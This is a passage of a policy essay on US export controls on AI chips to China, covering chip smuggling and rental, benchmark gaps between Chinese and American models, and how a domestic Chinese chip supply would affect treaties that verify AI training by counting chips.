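Epoch AI's estimate combines two methods. One counts chips that disappeared outside China, using indictments and press investigations, and scales the total up for undetected cases, which gives 530,000. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each handles, which gives 700,000. The greatest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent, which is the main reason its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its median is higher than Zakaria's mostly because Epoch AI assumes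 that more of the smuggled chips were Nvidia's powerful Blackwells.

Publicly alleged cases of chip diversion alone add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Courts have not yet ruled on most of them, and some of the chips may never have reached China. In the largest case, US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Super Micro diverted servers worth $2.5 billion.

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. That is more than three times the number of H200s that mainland China has received under the new licences. Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such renting was generally legal, but American officials suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips ended up in China, because an audit by Nvidia in late 2025 located only about 86,000 of them. Megaspeed denies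 smuggling, and Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses.

Chinese developers probably get more compute from rental than from smuggled chips, but nobody outside the cloud companies can measure how much they rent. Zakaria asked the four largest American providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would say. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only narrow the amount to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper limit is far above what Corvino thinks Chinese developers could use.

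Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel between China and a foreign data centre. This seems mistaken, since most of the data exchanged during training moves between chips in the same building. A developer in Beijing only has to send the training data and instructions and collect the finished model. China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle. If rented chips do work for large training runs, the American rule of November 2026 on remote access threatens China's largest single source of compute.

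### DeepSeek's experience with Ascend

DeepSeek tried to train R2, the planned successor to its R1 model, on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to press reports from August 2025, it could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

Training a model demands more of a chip than running a finished one. Thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks, and if one fails, the others usually have to stop and resume from the last saved copy. If each chip fails on average once every 50,000 hours, or about six years, a cluster of 10,000 will have a failure every five hours. If the chips failed five times as often, the cluster would be interrupted every hour and might spend much of its time recovering. A company running a finished model can divide its chips into small independent groups, so a failure affects only some users, and only briefly.

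DeepSeek has since divided its work along these lines. It released a model tailored to Huawei's chips, and it plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That site would equal about 80,000 H100s in arithmetic speed and roughly 160,000 in memory bandwidth. But DeepSeek and the other leading Chinese laboratories were still training largely on Nvidia chips in September 2026, according to the Bloomberg story in The Straits Times.

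The failed run is evidence that the controls delayed DeepSeek, since it would have had less reason to try Ascend chips if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted. But this is one company's experience with the chips and software of 2025. Huawei has since released new versions of both, and if a leading model were successfully trained on Ascend chips, that would show the problem had been temporary.

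### Laboratories that run short

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could put huge amounts of compute into next-generation research. He gave Chinese companies less than a 20 per cent chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years.

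Chinese AI companies have an interest in making these complaints. A laboratory that is behind would rather blame its chips than its researchers, and the companies have to persuade their own government to let them import H200s. Still, their behaviour supports what they say. Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* reported that Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, nearly reached the limit of its servers and paused new subscriptions while it added capacity. Chinese financing documents indicate that Moonshot also rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, though the company disputes them.

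American companies also run out of capacity when a model becomes popular, but they can order more of the best chips. A Chinese company has to wait for Huawei, apply to two governments, or rent capacity abroad.

Lin's remark also suggests that a chip shortage does the most damage to research, which a company cuts because it has to serve paying customers first. The missing experiments would affect its models a year or more later.

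### The gap between Chinese and American models

Researchers measure the gap in months by testing many models on the same tasks and finding when an American model first reached the score of a new Chinese one. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The gap stayed between four and 14 months.

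The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, including some on tasks it has never published. In spring 2026, it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it to be about eight months behind. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed that model, released in June, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a gap of six months. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind in cyber skills. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls, so it has some interest in the result, though it is unclear whether a large or small gap would suit the department better.

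Several other comparisons measure how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones. They are relevant because the leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the leading closed ones are American. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the gap at four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI measured in October 2025. A Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* also gives four months. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to the news site The Decoder.

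| Comparison | Period or model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese and American models | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, open and closed models | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, open and closed models | 2026 | 4–7 months |

The gap may have narrowed slightly since early 2025, but the figures show no dramatic change. Up to the summer of 2026, they also do not support the prediction that Chinese models would fall steadily further behind as training needed more compute.

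In July 2026 some observers concluded that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had closed the gap between Chinese and American AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

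Kimi K3 trailed the best American models on harder tests. The Decoder reported that it solved about 39 per cent of the most difficult tier of FrontierMath, a collection of expert-level mathematics problems, while some American models scored close to 90. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the best American models reached 28.5. In another test, on 41 weaknesses in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control, whereas the best models did in about half the cases. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* points out that the model's preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index falls exactly on the earlier Chinese trend.

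GLM-5.2's results are similarly uneven. On a public test of graduate-level science questions, it scored 91 per cent to GPT-5.5's 96. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, it scored 42 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78. Questions from public tests can end up in a model's training data, deliberately or by accident, and raise its score. The two tests also measure different skills, but the private one probably better reflects how the models compare on unfamiliar work.

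Performance gaps expressed as percentages can be misleading. Bloomberg's research arm calculated that Chinese models' shortfall fell from 9 per cent in May 2026 to 6 per cent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent in October. When the leading models score 95 per cent on a test, a rival that improves from 85 to 92 closes most of the gap, but it may be no nearer to them on harder problems that the test leaves out.

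In the most recent assessment, however, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote on 27 November that the gap could reach nine months, and blamed export controls, immature Chinese chip systems and a crackdown on copying from American models.

### Good models from little compute

Chinese developers are much further behind in training compute than in model quality. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of many models, though it calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

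| Model | Release | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 350 | 139 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated version | March 2025 | 3.4 | 137 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145 |

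Kimi K2 Thinking used a fifth as much compute as GPT-4, which was 32 months older. But its score matched that of OpenAI's o4-mini, released seven months before it. Better methods, better data and learning from other models made up more than two years of its lag in compute.

A run of this size needs surprisingly few chips. If 2,000 H800s worked at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they could do Kimi K2 Thinking's 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations in about two months:

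4.2 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2,000 × 0.4 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 5.3 million seconds, or 61 days

China had hundreds of times that many H100-equivalents, so the controls evidently did not stop Chinese laboratories from getting enough chips for a final run like this one. But most of the country's compute belonged to other companies or was serving users, and a laboratory usually uses far more compute on experiments and abandoned attempts than on the final run. By 2026 Moonshot was also training much larger models, such as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights.

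### Does scarcity make developers more efficient?

The table lends some support to the idea that Chinese developers learned to use chips more efficiently because they were short of them. Analysts at Bloomberg's research arm likewise think that American laboratories use their plentiful Nvidia chips to get the best possible performance, while Chinese laboratories economize and may give up some performance.

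*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that, after the controls of October 2022, Chinese research papers focused relatively more on compressing models and on running and adapting them with little computation. The study also counted how often programmers copied open-source projects related to language models in order to work on them. In the weeks around major American policy announcements, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per Chinese project, or about one more copy a week for every seven projects, compared with 0.012 per American project.

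Jin and colleagues describe these results as associations. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the 2022 controls, which drew researchers everywhere into work on language models. Chinese companies also had commercial reasons to economise, because they charged much less than American ones for the same service. The comparison with American programmers accounts for some of these other influences, but not for events that affected China more.

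Even if scarcity did lead to better methods, a company with more chips can use those methods too. Suppose an American laboratory has 100,000 chips, a Chinese one has 10,000, and the Chinese laboratory finds a way to train a model with half the computation. Once it publishes the method, both can do twice as much training with the chips they have. The American laboratory is still ahead by ten to one, and the gap has grown from 90,000 chips to the equivalent of 180,000.

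Chinese laboratories publish much more about their methods than their American competitors do, so a new method often doesn't give them an advantage for long. The advantage would last longer if they kept their methods secret or if those methods suited only weak chips. For example, software that makes up for slow links between H800s is less useful to a laboratory with faster links.

Efficiency matters more if the concern is what a model can do rather than which country is ahead. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. That ability does not depend on how many chips American companies have, and anyone who downloads the model can try the same thing.

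### Why the gap doesn't measure the effect of the controls

A six-month gap could mean that the controls work very well or that they hardly matter. Two sets of invented numbers, in months, fit it equally well:

| | Large effect | Small effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gap if there had been no controls | 1 | 5 |
| Added by controls that nobody evades | +8 | +2 |
| Removed by smuggling and rental | −3 | −1 |
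| Observed gap | 6 | 6 |

The controls, as enforced, set Chinese AI back by five months in the first case and by one month in the second. Nobody can observe the first row. Chinese laboratories might have been behind anyway, because American companies started earlier and had more money. Access to chips does not guarantee success. Mistral, a French company, can buy any Nvidia chip it can afford, but its Medium 3 model of May 2025 scored 135 on Epoch AI's index, against 142 for the DeepSeek-R1 version released that month.

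The controls may also have helped American laboratories directly. Advanced chips have been scarce, so a chip that Nvidia could not sell to China usually went to another customer, often an American one. Part of the gap could therefore come from faster American progress.

Smuggling also matters for Chinese chipmakers. The 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled have about as much computing power as 860,000 Ascend 910Cs, which is more 910Cs than Huawei had made by the end of 2025. But Huawei was too short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to fill many more orders, so for now smuggling probably takes few sales from it, although it lets customers keep using Nvidia's software. Once Huawei can make more chips, smuggled ones will compete with them directly.

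The Cipher Brief quotes a defender of the controls who argues that, even with current smuggling, they "impose a large differential cost" on Chinese AI. Grey-market prices in China support at least part of this claim. Resellers there charge up to twice the original price for servers, according to Epoch AI, and a company that pays double gets half as many chips for its money.

Learning from American models narrows the gap further. The most disputed form is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. According to The Decoder, the weak results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in cyber tests fit the accusation. A distilled model would tend to be worse at hacking because American companies block many requests for help with it, which leaves fewer answers to train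 on. But Moonshot may have put less effort into that skill.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, a post of 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into two parts. One is homegrown and rests on domestic compute, talent and data. The other comes from the United States and includes smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and research help from American models. The authors would rather know how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down than how large it is now. A laboratory that depends on copying would slow down with those companies, while one with enough chips and ideas of its own would catch up.

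The gap between the best models also doesn't measure how much AI each country can run. A laboratory with few chips can still produce one excellent model, but it can't offer that model to hundreds of millions of people. Moonshot's pause in subscriptions reflected this kind of shortage. The historian Chris Miller concluded in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) that the controls had given the United States a commanding lead in some respects, though it might not last. That judgement still holds for the quantity of compute. It is plausible that China's best models are a few months behind where they would otherwise be, but the evidence does not rule out a much smaller delay.

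### Data that would separate the causes

A useful missing number is the amount of compute that Chinese companies rent. Zakaria recommends that the US government require cloud providers to identify their customers, as the Biden administration proposed in January 2024. Such records would show how many chips each laboratory used and when. Knowing how each laboratory divided its chips among training, experiments and serving customers would help even more, because a shortage of chips for experiments has a delayed effect.

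The November 2026 rule on remote access could provide a test, because some Chinese laboratories rent far more foreign compute than others. Researchers could compare the heavy renters with the other laboratories before and after the rule, as Liu and colleagues did for importers affected by the American rule of 2007. If the heavy renters' models fell behind over the following year, that would be good evidence that a lack of compute had held them back. If they kept pace, either chips mattered less than McGuire thinks or the renters had found other sources of compute.

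The crackdown on distillation complicates this test, because it began to take effect at about the same time. If the gap widens in 2027, the cause could be the crackdown or a shortage of compute. Researchers might separate the two by looking at individual skills. Losing access to American models' answers should hurt Chinese models most in the skills where they had been closest to American ones, such as front-end coding. A shortage of compute should affect a broader range of skills, and should also lead to higher prices, stricter usage limits and longer waits between large new models.

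Tests that developers have never seen would make all these comparisons more reliable, and CAISI already has some. But China has perhaps ten labs that train leading models, and a single failed training run can set one of them back by several months, just as an unusually good idea can move it ahead by as much.

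## What a separate Chinese chip supply would do to future limits on AI

The United States can limit Chinese AI through chips only while China needs chips, tools or memory from abroad. If export controls end that need sooner, they weaken later limits that depend on it, including limits both countries might want. Whether delaying Chinese AI now is worth that loss depends mostly on when the most dangerous AI arrives.

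### Cutting off supply now or later

Export controls tend to end the dependence that makes them effective, and not only among the companies they target. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, followed American suppliers whose Chinese customers were put on US export-control lists. The listed companies found new suppliers in China. The American suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not listed, probably because they feared these customers would pass the goods on. The US therefore lost some of its leverage over companies it had not restricted.

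Whether it is better to cut off China's chips now or later can depend on when dangerous AI comes within reach, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose China becomes self-sufficient in eight years if Washington cuts off chips today, and in twelve if Washington keeps selling until dangerous AI is within reach. If that moment comes within eight years, the early cut-off is worth 10 to the United States, because China will have been short of compute all along. The late cut-off is worth only 4, because China will already own a large stock of imported chips. If the moment comes in years nine to twelve, the late cut-off is still worth 4, but the early one is worth nothing because China can already supply itself. After year twelve, neither is worth anything.

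| When dangerous AI is expected | Chance in years 1–8 | Chance in years 9–12 | Value of cutting off now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon | 80% | 10% | 8.0 | 3.6 |
| In about ten years | 30% | 50% | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Much later | 10% | 20% | 1.0 | 1.2 |

If *p* is the chance that the moment comes in the first eight years and *q* the chance that it comes in the next four, cutting off now is better when:

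10*p* > 4(*p* + *q*), or *p* > ⅔*q*

Waiting is better only if the danger is at least one and a half times as likely to arrive in the later period as in the earlier one. Dario Amodei's forecast of AI smarter than almost all humans by 2026 or 2027 falls in the top row. Someone who expects such AI in the 2040s has little reason to prefer either policy on these grounds, since China will probably have its own chips by then either way.

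The example favors waiting because it assumes that continued sales would keep China dependent for longer. Beijing's limits on the H20 and H200 suggest that this is no longer true. If China will be self-sufficient in eight years whatever Washington does, waiting gains nothing in the later period, so cutting off sales now is always better. The case for waiting was stronger before 2018, when Chinese companies still trusted their American suppliers. Controls on chipmaking tools also change the calculation because they may delay self-sufficiency rather than hasten it.

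The United States could also use its influence to bargain for a concession, such as a Chinese promise to limit AI training, but it would have to say what China must do for the controls to end. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* noted in 2024 that the controls had no end date or conditions for withdrawal. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, wanted "as large of a lead as possible", a goal that no Chinese concession could satisfy.

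### Trade bans and CFC factories

The Montreal Protocol faced a similar risk. CFCs are far easier to make than AI chips, and China, India and several other developing countries could make their own. If those countries had stayed outside the treaty, their growing output could eventually have offset much of the rich countries' cuts.

The treaty addressed this by restricting trade with non-members, a tool that an OECD study calls novel. A country outside the treaty could still make CFCs for its own refrigerators, but it lost foreign buyers for the CFCs and risked losing buyers abroad for the refrigerators too. Each new member shrank the market left to non-members.

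This pressure came from access to foreign customers, which a country cannot replace by building a CFC plant. The chip controls instead withhold a supply that domestic factories can replace. A future AI agreement could also restrict access to foreign customers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for example, lists economic sanctions among its means of enforcement, and sanctions on a country's exports would still hurt its economy after it had learned to make its own chips. But they would be expensive to use against an exporter as large as China.

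Developing countries also got later deadlines, and the treaty made sure they could buy CFCs in the meantime. *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* at first let producers elsewhere exceed their 1986 output by up to 10 per cent to meet the "basic domestic needs" of these countries. Developing countries had less reason to build their own plants because they could import CFCs and knew the deadline would limit the time a new plant had to pay for itself.

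Even so, China's CFC production kept growing for years. It peaked at 55,000 tonnes in 1998, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Ozone layer issues*. Rich countries had stopped making CFCs for most purposes more than two years earlier, and by 1998 China was the world's largest producer. On 1 July 2007, two and a half years before the deadline, China shut five of its six remaining plants, according to UN News' *China closes ozone depleting chemical plants as part of UN initiative*. That left about 550 tonnes a year, all for asthma inhalers.

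So the ozone regime allowed a separate Chinese supply for well over a decade and then ended it. Enforcement was imperfect, with a black market in CFCs during the phase-out and more recent signs of illegal production, but China still gave up an industry it was fully able to keep.

### Which of these tools needed a substitute

The trade ban depended on substitutes for CFCs. Countries could accept joining because they could switch to other refrigerants, and members could refuse CFC refrigerators because they could buy other kinds. If refrigeration had required CFCs, countries would have had to choose between it and foreign trade, and many would probably not have joined.

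The later deadlines also relied on substitutes, since the extra years gave factories time to adopt them. So did compensation, which paid for switching to them. China and India wanted compensation before they would join, and it reached China partly through a project described by the World Bank (2014).

Neither counting CFC production nor providing extra supply for developing countries required a substitute for CFCs, so both measures could in principle be applied to AI chips. However, continued supply discouraged new CFC plants partly because everyone expected demand for CFCs to disappear. Demand for compute is growing, so a Chinese company that can import chips still has good reason to invest in making them. This leaves counting chip production as the measure that could carry over, and the main proposals for an AI treaty also rely on it.

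### Treaties that count chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. If 16 H100s work at 40 per cent of their peak speed, reaching the banned size takes them:

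10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 0.4 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 158 million seconds, or 5 years

Small groups of chips are therefore fairly harmless under these rules, as long as nobody secretly links many of them. To prevent that, the coalition would locate existing chips and track new ones from the factory. The draft says this tracking "relies on the concentrated chip supply chain".

Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, while secret data centres may be hard to detect, and distributed training makes small ones more useful. In favour of export controls, they argue that keeping compute in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that have to take part in monitoring. Strong controls, combined with very good security for model weights, might make a treaty unnecessary, because the United States could regulate the most advanced AI by itself,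 "at least in the short term".

That qualification matters because the same controls may help create a second supply. The draft agreement warns that a longer delay in reaching a deal makes it more likely that hardware will spread and supply-chain bottlenecks will loosen. If the controls also speed up Chinese chipmaking, they shorten the time left to agree on monitoring, even as they make it easier in the first years.

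Inspectors could still count a separate Chinese supply, because it too runs through a handful of factories, mainly SMIC's for logic dies and CXMT's for high-bandwidth memory. They could compare the output of dies and memory, since a large surplus of either would suggest that chips were missing from the count. But they would need Beijing's permission to enter the factories. When TSMC made all advanced AI chips, the United States and its allies could count and withhold them without asking China.

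Small errors in counting chips would also matter more as Chinese output grew. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 880,000 H100-equivalents this year. If 1 per cent of them went missing, those 8,800 could complete a banned training run in a little over three days, at the same 40 per cent of peak speed. A hundred would take most of a year. A treaty signed before Chinese production expands would therefore be easier to verify than the same treaty signed in 2030.

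### China as an equal party

However, China might be more willing to sign a treaty limiting AI training if it had its own supply of chips. While it depends on American chips, Washington can already restrict its compute and has less need to offer anything in return. Beijing may also suspect that a treaty would make its disadvantage permanent. With its own supply, China would be agreeing to forgo training it could otherwise do, and it could insist that American companies accept the same limit.

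The draft agreement assumes something close to this equality. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council, and each would check the other's compliance through its own intelligence services and shared inspections. The draft accepts that the United States would give up its technological lead. The ozone treaty also offers some support, because developing countries won later deadlines partly through their ability to stay outside the treaty and make CFCs themselves.

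But a country that is able to bargain over a limit may not want one. A country that is behind may gain more from a cap on both sides, since it stops the leader from pulling further ahead. A large domestic chip industry would also lobby against limits on its best customers. DuPont came to support limits on CFCs because it could sell the replacements at higher margins, but Huawei would have no safer product to sell in place of its Ascend chips.

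Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will still be far behind Nvidia in 2030. If China will sign an agreement only after catching up in chips, that would be too late if dangerous AI arrives within a few years. The argument that self-sufficiency helps is plausible but rests on little evidence, because nobody has tested it in a real negotiation over AI training.

### Ascend chips abroad

A Chinese supply would affect other countries too, because they could buy from it. Huawei leads what The Straits Times describes as a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese technology, but it has had trouble finding enough chips to sell. In 2025 it offered buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia a couple of thousand processors, all of them its second-best model.

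According to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026), Huawei offered Egypt 2,008 chips in August 2026. Of these, 1,408 were top-end Ascend 950s for training, and the rest were for running models. The whole order would have matched a few hundred of Nvidia's best chips in computing power, and was about 0.1 per cent of the Ascends Huawei expects to make this year. It would still have been the first confirmed export of Ascends, and the State Department began assembling a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Two weeks later Egypt announced a $1 billion data centre with Nvidia technology (*Egypte zet stap naar eerste AI-datacenter met Nvidia*, Nieuws.nl, 2026).

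Huawei lost that contest, but its bid evidently improved the Americans' offer. A buyer with two sellers can also resist conditions on how it uses the chips. If Washington wanted Egypt to accept inspections under a future agreement, it could no longer rely on threatening not to sell.

Malaysia may be a better prospect for Huawei. Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) reported in September that the country was leaning towards Ascends for a $494 million state AI project despite American opposition, though *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) found that it had not announced a supplier. In November the United States extended licence requirements for Nvidia's chips to Malaysia, which probably made Huawei look more attractive. *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge* (Chen,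 2026) reported that Huawei also planned to launch its AI chips in South Korea in the last quarter of 2026. Its regional cloud chief has talked of Latin America as well.

Renting may grow faster than exports, because Huawei can rent foreigners computing power from chips that stay in China. In mid-November, a cluster of Ascend 950DTs worth 1 billion yuan ($150 million) opened to customers abroad from a southern Chinese city, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). On 30 November, Huawei opened its Ascend 950 cloud service to overseas customers. The company says the service can keep a training run going for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

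A future agreement with Beijing to limit AI could cover chips that are rented out but stay in China, because one government can count them and switch them off. Limiting chips exported to Malaysia or Egypt would also require those governments' cooperation. The draft agreement would keep export controls on AI chips and the inputs for making them, and China would then have to apply such controls to Huawei.

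### Costs to American and allied companies

The controls could also shorten the American lead by taking revenue from the companies that maintain it. Crosignani and colleagues found that when Chinese companies went onto the control lists, their American suppliers' share prices fell about 2.5 per cent more than market movements would explain. The suppliers lost an average of $857 million in market value, and $130 billion in total. Compared with similar firms, they also lost revenue, profits and employees, and over three years they showed no sign of replacing their Chinese customers with others elsewhere. Their capital spending did not fall significantly.

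The $130 billion is a fall in the companies' market value, not in their sales. CSIS presented it as losses suffered by American semiconductor companies after the October 2022 rules, but the study covers many industries and also includes earlier additions to the lists.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, modelled the effect of lost chip sales to China in *Decoupling Risks*. If American chip companies could sell nothing to China, they would lose about $77 billion in the first year, or 24 per cent of their 2024 revenue. They normally spend 17.7 per cent of revenue on R&D, so their research budgets would fall by about $14 billion. The actual controls are much narrower. In the mildest case modelled, the companies would lose a tenth of their Chinese sales, which would reduce revenue by $7.7 billion and R&D by a little over $1 billion.

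ITIF divides the lost sales among other countries according to their existing market shares, so it estimates that under full decoupling South Korean companies would gain $21 billion and Chinese companies only $9 billion. The estimate doesn't account for Jensen Huang's warning that a protected home market would make Chinese companies stronger. It also counts every chip refused to China as a lost sale, although in a shortage Nvidia can sell it to someone else.

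R&D at chip companies in the United States and allied countries has held up so far. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined 30 leading companies and found no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed innovation. It grouped the companies by what their managers had told investors about the controls, then compared R&D spending in the two years before and after.

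| Restriction | Rise in R&D, affected companies | Rise in R&D, other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Entity List entry, 2019 | About 30% | About 30% |
| Controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools, 2022 | 68% | 27% |

The second row does not show that the controls encouraged research, because most of the companies affected by the 2022 rules sold AI chips or the means to make them, and the AI boom began soon afterwards. Their R&D might have grown even faster if they had kept their Chinese customers. The study also covers only two years after the 2022 rules, which is too short a time for Chinese competitors to win many customers outside China.

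These results are compatible with the losses Crosignani and colleagues found, because a company can lose a customer and still raise its R&D if the rest of its market is booming. The AI boom has probably hidden much of the cost of the controls to Nvidia and its suppliers. If the supply of AI chips catches up with demand, these companies will find it harder to replace Chinese customers, and Huawei will have more chips to offer everyone else.
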